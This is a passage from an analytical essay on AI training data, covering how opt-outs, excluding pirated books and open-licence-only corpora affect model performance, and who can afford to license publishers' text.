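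The economist Cowen gives a more practical reason in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*. Cowen consults language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects others to do the same, so a writer who persuades the models will reach the people who use them. Cowen advises writers to make work meant to persuade the models free to read, the opposite of what many newspapers are doing. In a post quoted by Corbet, the writer Kevin Kelly predicts that authors will soon pay AI companies to train on their books.

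However, one author's share of a corpus is tiny. Five million published words come to about seven million tokens, which is less than one part in a million of a ten-trillion-token corpus. In *Writing For The AIs*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers whether an essay defending atheism could make future models more atheist. He argues that the essay would hardly count if a model averages everything it has read about religion, and that a very capable model wouldn't need the essay if it works the question out for itself. He also thinks AI companies will probably train their models to be neutral on religion whatever the corpus contains. Goedecke also thinks it pointless to try to shape the character of future AIs by writing, but sees some value in teaching them ideas that they can pass on to human readers.

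Alexander reports that ChatGPT sometimes cites Alexander's own posts when answering questions. One author can supply much of a model's information on a subject that few people have written about, as RT did on the supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine. No single author can do this for religion or abortion, which many people have written about. So a specialist who opts out may leave a gap in a model's information, but is unlikely to change its values.

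The argument about influence is stronger for groups. One trade unionist or Catholic theologian who opts out barely changes the corpus, but the balance shifts if most members of either group do. Each person can therefore reasonably put control over their data first and still regret the overall result. Urging individuals to write more does not solve this problem, since each still gains almost no influence by staying in.

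Some people refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with influence. A novelist may not want to help a company that competes with novelists. Gwern acknowledges that models can identify anonymous authors by their style, which is a serious risk for anyone who writes under a repressive government. Alexander is uneasy about influencing models even if it works, and doubts that writers should want to impose their tastes on people a thousand years from now. Gwern and Cowen show at most that people who refuse lose influence over models, which doesn't justify a company using the text of someone who accepts that loss.

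Writers who stay in the data can't choose how models will represent them either. Alexander dislikes AI imitations of the blog's style because they reproduce its worst habits. Much of the text about a group may come from outsiders, and even text in the group's own language may leave out how its members live, as the text in FLEURS does.

### What small languages stand to lose

The evidence that refusing consent leads to a loss is strongest for fluency. Models learn a language from text in that language, and Norwegian models trained with copyrighted books and newspapers did better on Norwegian tests than models trained without them. But a model may still become fluent in a small language without its speakers' consent, because a few widely available sources may be enough for grammar and everyday vocabulary, as with standard Māori. Dialects and older speech are more at risk, because they may survive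 only in archives whose owners can refuse consent.

There is less evidence on cultural knowledge. Duncan and colleagues criticised a test set but did not examine any chatbot's knowledge. A model can learn about Māori history from English books even if it lacks Māori text, but what it learns may be mainly what outsiders chose to write down. The elders in Te Hiku's recordings talk about forgotten medicinal plants and what it was like to go to war, and some of that may exist nowhere else.

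There is almost no direct evidence on how withholding text affects the values in a model's answers. Waight and colleagues' comparison of 37 countries suggests that the slant of a language's text affects answers in that language, but it covered national languages, most of which have far more text than Māori. The danger is probably greatest where a government already supplies much of the online text, as in Uyghur, because every independent writer who withdraws increases the government's share. If Māori speakers withhold their text, models will instead fill the gap mostly with translations and with what they learned from English. Duncan and colleagues cite earlier work warning that multilingual models apply an "Anglocentric lens" to other cultures. Such a model could write faultless Māori but still answer a question about land or family as an English speaker would, and a grammar test would not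 detect this.

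## What compliant data costs in performance

The argument's fourth premise is that complying with data rights leaves a developer with a less capable model or higher expenses. The added expense depends largely on licence prices. Researchers can measure the loss of capability more directly by training models with and without the text in question.

How much performance a developer loses by using compliant data depends on how strict a standard it follows. The mildest standard is to honour opt-outs, which in practice means dropping websites whose robots.txt files bar AI crawlers. A stricter developer also refuses to train on pirated books. The strictest standard allows only text that is in the public domain or carries an open licence, which gives everyone permission to copy, change and share it. Even so, the strictest standard allows some text that the mildest excludes. The question-and-answer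 network Stack Exchange publishes its users' posts under an open licence but bars AI crawlers, so a developer following the strictest standard can use those posts, while one honouring opt-outs has to drop them.

### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the cost of honouring opt-outs the data compliance gap. To find it, they train two models that are identical except that one learns from a full corpus and the other from the same corpus without the opted-out text. On any test, the gap is

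G = S(full) − S(compliant)

where S is a model's score, so a positive gap means that compliance made the model worse. The gap varies with the test, the size of the models and the length of training, so no single figure can describe it.

Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu as the full corpus. To make the compliant one, they removed pages from sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages that Common Crawl had collected years earlier with permission. This removed 8% of the tokens. The compliant corpus had a slightly smaller share of news articles and pages about science and technology, and a larger share of personal blogs.

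They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Over ten standard tests, the full-corpus model averaged 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. This apparent benefit from honouring opt-outs is almost certainly noise. It comes from one test, WinoGrande, in which the model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The compliant model scored 57.5 on it and the full-corpus model 52.2, when guessing would give 50. Without WinoGrande, the full-corpus model leads by 0.3 points, with an average of 41.4 against 41.1.

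There is no obvious reason why text from blocked websites would make a model worse at WinoGrande. Two models trained on the same text can differ by chance, and Fan and colleagues trained only one of each kind. Some tests were too hard to reveal a gap. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing.

To simulate a web where every newspaper had opted out, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus. This cut another 4% of the tokens but changed the average by no more than 0.2 points. One reason may be that copies of news articles survive on other sites. The share of documents that had a long passage in common with a New York Times page was 0.354% in the full corpus and 0.267% in the compliant one, and many of the compliant corpus's matches were republished articles.

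The compliant model did perform worse on two narrower kinds of question. It was worse at recalling facts that appear in tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables are common on the science and medical sites that opted out, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims.

### Adding the excluded text at the end

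Training each model from scratch is expensive, so Fan and colleagues also used a cheaper method. They took one model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text and trained copies of it on 100 billion more tokens each, making smaller and smaller adjustments, as developers usually do at the end of pretraining. One copy got only compliant text in this last stage. The others got the same text with some of the excluded news, medical, or maths and science sites put back. The difference in scores between the compliant copy and the others approximates the gap.

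Medicine showed the clearest effect. Restoring medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, a gap of 1.6 points. Restoring the other kinds of site left the score between 61.2 and 61.6, which Fan and colleagues treat as random variation. But PubMedQA's test set has only 500 questions, so 1.6 points is eight answers. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

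√(p(1 − p)/n)

which comes to about 2.2 points here. (The uncertainty in the difference may be smaller, because both models answered the same questions.) In a shorter version of the experiment, with 90 billion tokens followed by 10 billion, restoring medical text lowered the score slightly, from 57.4 to 57.0.

A second test, on claims about public health and science, supports the medical result. Restoring medical sites raised the score from 44.5 to 46.9 in the longer run and from 41.5 to 42.1 in the shorter run. Together, the two tests make a small medical gap plausible, but they don't establish its size.

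The method is much less informative about news, because the researchers restored so little of it. Their medical set contained about 10 billion tokens and their news set about 1 billion, and they mixed each into 4.5 trillion tokens of compliant text in proportion to its size. The last 100 billion tokens would therefore have included about 220 million tokens of restored medical text but only 22 million of restored news, which is very little for a model to learn from.

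Some knowledge specific to the New York Times seemed to disappear. Fan and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the newspaper's articles. The full-corpus model trained on 100 billion tokens got 28.9% right and the compliant model 27.5%, a difference of about one standard error. Guessing would get 25%. A compliant model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%, so more training on other text can make up for a loss this small. The models were probably too small to learn much from the articles anyway. GPT-4o got 89.8% of the same questions right without being shown the articles.

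These experiments test a change in the mix of text more than a shortage of it. The models trained from scratch used 100 billion tokens out of several trillion, so neither ran out. A developer that already uses all the text it can find would have less to train on, but an 8% cut should matter little. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula in which one part of the average prediction loss is proportional to D^−0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. Cutting D by 8% multiplies this part by 0.92^−0.28, or about 1.024. For a large model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total loss would rise by about 0.002, from roughly 1.9. A developer could also repeat some of the remaining text to make up the difference. But the formula describes an average over all text, so it can't predict how much worse a model would do on a subject whose main sources have withdrawn.

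### A larger model that honours opt-outs

Apertus, the Swiss model family, applies nearly the same rule at a much larger scale. Its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models each trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to *Apertus*, the developers ranked web domains by how much text they supplied and checked the robots.txt files of up to a million in English and a million in other languages. They kept a site if they could not retrieve its file.

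English lost about 8% of its tokens and the other languages about 4%, so any loss in performance from the missing text should be larger in English. The table compares the models before post-training with two well-known model families from 2024 and one from 2025. The scores for factual knowledge include MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions on subjects from law to physics.

| Model | Released | General language tests | Factual knowledge tests | MMLU alone |
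|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 2025 | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 80.7 |

The smaller Apertus model does about as well as its rivals overall. The larger one matches Llama on general language, but on factual knowledge it trails Llama by almost 8 points and Qwen3 by 10. Qwen3 is from the same year and is less than half the size of the larger Apertus model.

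Opt-outs may explain part of this, since larger models can absorb more of a corpus and so can lose more when text is removed. But Apertus differs from the others in many ways. Its developers gave about 40% of the training text to languages other than English, removed the most toxic documents and left about 2% of tokens out of the training objective so that the models would memorise less. Qwen3 trained on more than twice as many tokens. The larger Apertus model also scored slightly below the smaller one on questions about Switzerland (60.2 against 62.1), although both trained on similar text. That suggests something besides missing websites limited the larger model's performance.

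Apertus shows that a developer can honour opt-outs and still build a useful large model, but not whether honouring them reduced the model's performance. To find out, someone would have to train a second 70-billion-parameter model with the missing 8% restored.

### Doing without pirated books

Unlike most web pages, books stay coherent over hundreds of pages. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a Meta engineer who said that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". The court explains that long, consistent texts help a model work with more material at once, but it does not say how much worse Llama would have been without books.

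Much of the research concerns Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Meta trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 on it.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested whether commercial models were more accurate on books in Books3 than on other books. They hid a character's name in a passage and asked the model to supply it, using 12,916 books, about half of them from Books3. Pirates may prefer books that people discuss widely online, and models could learn names from those discussions, so Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication instead of a simple comparison. Books3 covers some years much better than others, so if models are unusually accurate on books from the better-covered years, the collection is a likely reason.

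A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by an estimated 21% to 23% for OpenAI's GPT models and 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The estimates showed no effect for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The effect was larger for less popular books, perhaps because models can learn about famous ones from reviews and summaries.

A reply, *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, calls the result an artifact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The method assumes that a book's publication year affects a model's knowledge of it only through Books3. That assumption could fail if people wrote more online about books from certain years. The objection about performance is stronger, and Jia and Nagaraj also call the test narrow. A model that can name a character in an obscure novel is not necessarily better at writing, reasoning or coding. So the study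 is better evidence that models lose knowledge of particular books than that they lose general ability.

*Stacked from One* (2026) used a broader measure, how well models predict test text that included scientific papers and old novels. It continued pretraining models to handle longer inputs, with or without Books3, and the versions without the books made worse predictions. This fits Meta's view that books help with long documents, but better prediction does not always mean better answers.

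The best controlled evidence comes from Norway, where the National Library and two universities worked with publishers' permission. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues built one corpus without publisher-controlled books and newspapers, and a larger one that included them. Both contained ordinary web text. Excluding all publisher-controlled books and newspapers is a stricter rule than refusing pirated copies, since a developer who rejects piracy can still buy books.

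The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each corpus and compared the two on 28 tasks, mostly in Norwegian. The model trained with the protected material scored 6.73% higher on average. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the corpus with protected material had twice as many words, so the other was repeated more often. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more varied text of any kind.

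To see which material helped, they gave the model without protected text another 10,000 steps of training on different selections.

| Added text | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

These models were trained for longer than the one they started from, and no control model used the extra steps to train on ordinary text. The differences between the rows are therefore more reliable than the gains themselves. They suggest that newspapers helped much more than novels on these tests. However, few of the tests would measure what a model learns from novels, and the model trained on fiction wrote the most varied text.

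The advantage nearly vanished when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a French model trained mainly on English, and continued its pretraining on the two Norwegian corpora. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that extra text may make less difference to a model already trained on a lot of it, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have contained similar material. If the second explanation is right, the apparently compliant model benefited from protected text that Mistral had used.

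Norwegian newspapers seem to matter more than English ones did in Fan and colleagues' experiment, probably because a small language has fewer substitutes for any one publisher's text. After seeing the Norwegian project's results, some rightholders objected and demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering their newspapers. The researchers removed about a billion words, a small part of the corpus, and trained new models for release that performed as well as the old ones.

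### Using only open text

The strictest standard removes most of the web, because few sites put an open licence on their pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gathers eight terabytes of material that meets this standard from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, US government documents, British parliamentary debates and books old enough to be out of copyright. The researchers left out sources whose licences they could not trust, since people often repost protected work under a false open licence. They also excluded text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on protected text can carry an open licence.

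The cleanest test compared identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile averaged 40.8, compared with 43.7 for the one trained on FineWeb and 39.6 for the one trained on the Pile, an older corpus that includes Books3. The gap of about 3 points between open text and FineWeb is much larger than any gap Fan and colleagues found from opt-outs.

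Two tests account for about 70% of that gap. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a description, the open model scored 39.9 and the FineWeb model 48.2. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, they scored 65.8 and 73.4. The open model did as well or slightly better on exam-style questions. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile. People share such writing freely online, but seldom with a licence that lets everyone reuse it.

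Kandpal and colleagues also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The table compares them with models of similar size.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, shorter training | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
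| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma beats Llama 1 and 2 on average, although Meta trained them on pirated books. The comparison favours open text, though, because the Llama models date from 2023 and developers learned a lot about training in the two years before Comma appeared. Comma's lead also depends on code, which programmers often release under open licences. Without the two coding tests, Llama 1 leads the first Comma model by 59.9 to 58.9. Qwen3, released the same year as Comma, scores far higher than both Comma models, but it was trained on at least 18 times as many tokens.

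A developer restricted to open text could not easily match that training. After filtering, the Common Pile has about 1,840 gigabytes of text, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the paper's ratio of gigabytes to tokens. Kandpal and colleagues reached 1 trillion tokens by repeating the better sources six times, and for 2 trillion they repeated some up to 16 times. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion would take almost 80 passes through the whole collection, and a model learns less from each repetition. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is growing, but it would have to grow enormously to provide that many tokens without repetition.

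Other languages have even less openly licensed text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest such collection in German to date, which has 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is about 1% of the amount used to train Apertus.

Open text also represents some viewpoints more than others. In Comma's main training mix, academic papers supply about a third of the tokens and news only 0.038%. The openly licensed news outlets include Global Voices, the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service and Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. With so few outlets, one outlet's choice of licence can noticeably change the balance of news. A developer that used only open text would avoid most disputes over consent, but its model would learn about politics mainly from encyclopedias, official records and scholars.

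### Why small tests may understate the cost

All the controlled experiments used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the only one on opt-outs used a model of 1.5 billion. Jia and Nagaraj found an effect of Books3 in the larger Llama but not in the smaller one, which suggests that the effect depends on model size. Fan and colleagues warn that small models memorise less and give noisier results. A large model might gain more from an archive of medical journals or newspapers, and so lose more without it. No developer has published a comparison of frontier models with and without opted-out text, although the largest companies could afford one.

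Fan and colleagues' study and Apertus both use opt-outs from January 2025. An 8% loss may not be a good guide to later corpora, because the sites that supply the most text opt out most often, and a few more large withdrawals could remove a lot of text. The shared signal planned for 2027 may also make opting out easier.

The usual tests are also poorly suited to measuring what a model loses when it is trained only on compliant data. Most cover school subjects, common sense or code, for which the web has many interchangeable sources. They seldom measure knowledge of recent local news, such as last month's city council decisions, or how well a model writes an essay. Fan and colleagues included questions about recent events and political claims, and found no drop in performance after removing news publishers. But FineWeb-Edu selects for educational text, so neither corpus had as much news as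 a general web crawl. Average scores also cannot show whether a model describes a contested event differently while still getting the facts right.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers now train on a lot of synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training, such as textbook-style explanations or worked solutions. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, was an early success. About 40% of its training mix was synthetic, and it scored 84.8 on MMLU, compared with 79.9 for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* notes that, according to Microsoft, Phi-4 trained on no whole copyrighted books.

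Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text in another way. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, software checks the result, and training makes the successful steps more likely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this method to build R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. This training needed problems with checkable answers, but not essays or news reports.

Both methods have probably reduced the performance lost to compliance in maths and coding, but neither has replaced web text. DeepSeek started R1 from a model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A program can't check who was responsible for a riot the way it checks a sum, and a generator model can rephrase what it knows about an event but can't report one it never read about. No one appears to have measured the data compliance gap after large-scale reinforcement learning. The closest evidence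 is from Norway, where further training on about 5,000 instructions narrowed the difference between models built with and without protected text.

Synthetic data also makes compliance harder to define. Microsoft produced some of Phi-4's text with OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training data is secret. Apertus's developers used a scoring model built on Llama 3.1 to rank answers during post-training, and a Qwen model to judge answers on controversial subjects. Both developers could keep a protected article out of their own corpora and still benefit from another company's use of it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that by the second or third generation of such models, nobody can trace the original rightholders. A publisher's opt-out may barely reduce the performance of a compliant developer's model, because the developer can get some of the article's benefit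 from a model whose developer ignored the opt-out.

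## Who can afford to license the missing text

A developer that honours opt-outs can still train on a newspaper's archive if it pays the newspaper. Complying would then cost the developer money but would not weaken its model. Every compliant developer could add the missing text back to its corpus if licences were cheap and available to everyone, but if only a few can afford them, the rest will have to train without it.

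### What publishers sell

A publisher can sell text for training or sell live access, which lets a chatbot look up recent articles while it answers a question. Press Gazette, a British trade publication that keeps a running list of deals, describes both kinds. In July 2023 the Associated Press (AP) licensed its archive back to 1985 to OpenAI for training. Le Monde's 2025 agreement with Perplexity covers answers but excludes training. The New York Times sold Amazon both training rights and live access.

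Live access doesn't change the model's parameters, so it probably has little effect on the model's values. A chatbot that looks up a Reuters report can describe yesterday's vote accurately, but if someone asks it whether a tax is fair and it looks nothing up, the answer still comes from its training. Most new deals seem to be for live access. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a count of publicly known agreements, found 2 such deals in 2023 and 18 in 2025, and projected that they would make up 34 of the 36 deals in 2026.

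Some of these deals may have little to do with copyright. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, points out that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and so could not sue Google for infringing it. Google pays for a reliable feed, without the risk that Reddit will change its website or sue for breach of its terms.

Most contracts whose length is known run for two to five years. A model trained during that time would keep what it had learned, unless the contract required the developer to retire it. It is harder to tell whether the deals are exclusive. Informa, which publishes academic journals, called its deal with Microsoft non-exclusive. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive, but News Corp licensed archive material to Meta less than two years later, so any exclusivity must have been limited.

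The table gives some of the better-documented deals. Most of the prices come from news reports, not from the companies.

| Year | Buyer | Seller | Seller's country | Main language | Use | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google | Reddit | US | English | Training | About $60m a year |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Le Monde | France | French | Training and answers | Undisclosed |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Prisa Media | Spain | Spanish | Training and answers | Undisclosed |
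| 2024 | Microsoft | Informa | UK | English | Improving AI systems | Over $10m, then three annual payments |
| 2024 | OpenAI | News Corp | US | English | Training and answers | Over $250m for five years |
| 2025 | Mistral | Agence France-Presse | France | Six languages | Answers | Undisclosed |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Schibsted | Norway | Norwegian, Swedish | Answers | Undisclosed |
| 2025 | Amazon | New York Times | US | English | Training and answers | $20m to $25m a year |
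| 2026 | Amazon | Reach | UK | English | Amazon's Nova model and Alexa | Depends on use |
| 2026 | Meta | News Corp | US | English | Archive and new articles for Meta's AI tools | Up to $50m a year for at least three years |
| 2026 | Anthropic | AP | US | English | Live election results | Undisclosed |

News Corp's price of $50 million is small for a leading developer. It would have been about 1.4% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue, which was more than $3.5 billion. A university could not afford it. The same money would pay for 1,250 training runs like those in the experiment on text about AI behaviour, which each used about $40,000 of computing at $2 an hour per chip.

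Books cost more per word to license. A 2024 deal with HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book. At that rate, the 196,000 books in Books3 would cost $490 million, not counting the publishers' share. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 a book, roughly what a licence might have cost.

### Who gets paid

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public data deals, although four of them are lawsuits. OpenAI is the buyer in 16 news deals, not counting its dispute with the New York Times. Twelve are with publishers that work mainly in English, and the others are with Axel Springer, Le Monde, Prisa and Schibsted. No individually named seller on the list publishes mainly in a language with fewer speakers than Norwegian.

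One reason may be that developers gain most per negotiation from large publishers. An interviewee told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the biggest publisher. This approach would give it some text in many languages but only one newsroom's view of each country. It would also leave out countries where OpenAI sees no need for a deal. In January 2025, Indian publishers complained to a court in Delhi that OpenAI had signed partnerships abroad but none in India.

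English-language publishers dominate the licensing deals that AI companies announce, but perhaps not the full set of deals. Media and the Machine had found 91 deals by June 2026, while *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number at about 280 in April, counting all kinds of rightholder. A former Meta dealmaker guesses that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If that is roughly right, nobody outside the companies knows which languages or political positions the licensed text represents. Jia and colleagues' list also gives no price for 57 of its 73 entries.

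The people who wrote the text may have little say in the sale. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and, according to Jia and colleagues, passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with contributors.

### Opt-outs with one exception

A website can use robots.txt to let in a paying customer and keep everyone else out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others. All six newspapers' publishers have deals with OpenAI. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare data in which OpenAI's GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often bar and also the one they most often explicitly allow.

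For these newspapers, r(g), the fraction of a source's text that a compliant developer loses, can be zero for OpenAI and one for a rival that obeys the same robots.txt file. But the file is only indirect evidence of what a contract permits. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* notes that the Washington Post's agreement does not mention training. A publisher can also send articles directly to a customer, regardless of its robots.txt.

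Researchers lose access to text because robots.txt has no standard way to admit crawlers by purpose. A newspaper that wants to block commercial training but allow university research would have to name every research crawler. Even then, it could not admit Common Crawl for researchers alone, because companies use the same archive.

### Whether licensing favours the richest firms

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that copyright duties protect the biggest developers from competition. In an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, the EFF's Joe Mullin applies this argument to California's AB 412, which would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. Mullin writes that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and that owners can register some works without showing them to the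 public. A large company could hire lawyers to handle these problems, but a volunteer who adapts an open model could not. Amendments have exempted universities and government bodies, but not other nonprofits.

Mullin objects to paperwork, but the cost of negotiating licences could have a similar effect. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that relying on licences for scientific papers could mean only a few rich institutions can train models on them.

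The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, takes the opposite view. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, its head, Kupferschmid (2026), presents licensing as a foundation for AI development. Images, video and music provide some support for this. *Dream machine* (2026) describes an image generator that Getty trained only on its own licensed library and a video model that Moonvalley trained on licensed footage.

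Sag replies that narrow models like these are weak evidence about language models, which need trillions of tokens from varied sources. The New York Times would take about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. That is a good argument against a law that requires permission for every page, but a weaker one where developers may use text unless its owner opts out, as is generally the case in the EU. A developer there would need to license only the opted-out text, which was about 8% of the English tokens in the corpora that researchers checked. At that rate, 1.2 trillion of 15 trillion tokens would need licenses, spread over thousands of sites, but a company could get back much of the best-known journalism by negotiating with a few dozen publishers.

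Anthropic became a leading AI developer without any known news licence. It relied on fair use for years while its rivals paid publishers, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026). Its first known news deal came in November 2026 and let Claude show AP's results on the night of the US midterm elections. Some publishers had blocked its crawler to force it to negotiate, according to IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), and Claude had struggled with questions about current events. Anthropic may have bought other text privately, but its record suggests that the pressure to license news comes more from the need for current information than from any weakness in training without a newspaper's permission.

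Smaller companies have found terms that they can afford. ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search engine, promises publishers half of the revenue from answers that use their work, and more than 500 publications had joined by June 2025. But a publisher can also treat a small developer more harshly than a large one. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) points out that The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Politico had deals with OpenAI while suing Cohere, a much smaller Canadian company. (Large developers get sued too, OpenAI more than most.)

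### Collective licences and pay-per-crawl

A collective licence lets a developer pay one organisation for the work of many rightholders. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, consider such organisations especially well suited to AI licensing. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly called RSL, in a deal for its AI search engine, Scout. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that publishers of any size can take part and that the fee rises with the customer's revenue. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, says this pricing leaves room for new companies. Yahoo is an established company, so the claim remains untested.

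The collective divides the money according to how an answer uses an article and whether it credits the publisher. An article used to check a fact may earn less than one that supplies the substance of an answer. This works for search because software can record which articles it retrieved. Sag doubts that it could work for training, since nobody can reliably trace an answer to the texts behind it. A collective would have to use something like equal shares.

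If a licensing collective spread $1 billion evenly over 15 trillion tokens, someone whose posts came to 10,000 tokens would get 67 cents, which is below the $1 minimum for direct deposits at ASCAP, the American music collective. The New York Times would get about $3,200 for a year's output, but Amazon already pays the newspaper at least $20 million a year for its archive and new articles. Large publishers would therefore have a strong reason to stay out and negotiate alone.

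Pay-per-crawl schemes charge for each page instead. Under the one Cloudflare launched in 2025, a website sets a price, and a crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. This could suit small developers, because they would not need to negotiate. At a hypothetical price of one cent a page, 16 million pages from a newspaper would cost $160,000. But there seem to be no public figures on how many developers pay or what publishers earn, and a publisher that already gets millions from one customer may set its price far above a cent.

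None of these arrangements suits an open model. Its developer may have no revenue to share and can't count how often people use the model on their own computers. A public corpus is even harder to license, because anyone could download the text for free and the publisher would have little left to sell. The Norwegian project did get publishers' permission, but it had the support of a national library.

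### Whose views come back

Because a developer chooses which publishers to pay, licensing also gives it some control over the balance of viewpoints. Meta's deals of December 2025 included CNN, Le Monde and USA Today, as well as the conservative outlets Fox News and The Daily Caller. In November 2026 it added Condé Nast, the publisher of The New Yorker (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). OpenAI has paid both the Guardian and the owner of the New York Post. Both companies have paid publishers outside the political centre, but they don't have to explain their choices.

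In a 2021 article that Sag summarises, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that requiring permission would bias AI systems toward whatever data is cheap. Propaganda is among the cheapest text, since the people who write it want developers to have it. Judging by robots.txt files, opt-outs have multiplied the ratio of misinformation to reputable news in new crawls by almost 1.9. A rich developer that licensed half of the withheld reporting for training would cut that factor to about 1.3. A university using the same crawl could get a similar balance by filtering out misinformation sites, but it would still lack the reporting.

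## Whether developers gain by avoiding the rules

Some developers use withheld text without paying for it. The argument's fifth premise is that their models end up stronger or more widely used than they would have been if everyone had followed the same rules.

A developer can avoid a rule by breaking it and hoping nobody notices, or by regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging its business so that weaker rules apply. It might train its models in a permissive country, use a dataset somebody else collected, or keep a product out of a strict market. It might also distil a rival's model, which means training on that model's answers, and so benefit from text that the rival had to license, buy or defend using in court. Companies do all these things for other reasons too, so an example counts as arbitrage only if the rules influenced the choice.

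### Training abroad

Training in another country can protect a developer from a copyright claim, as it did when Getty sued Stability AI in London. But the case doesn't show that Stability trained abroad because of British law, since the London start-up might have rented American computers anyway.

In the clearest cases, developers moved their training to get access to chips, not to avoid copyright law. US export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, so Chinese companies have used them in other countries. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model at a data centre there. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a summary of The Information's *Chinese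 AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. That access was vital for training Kimi K3, the company's 2026 flagship.

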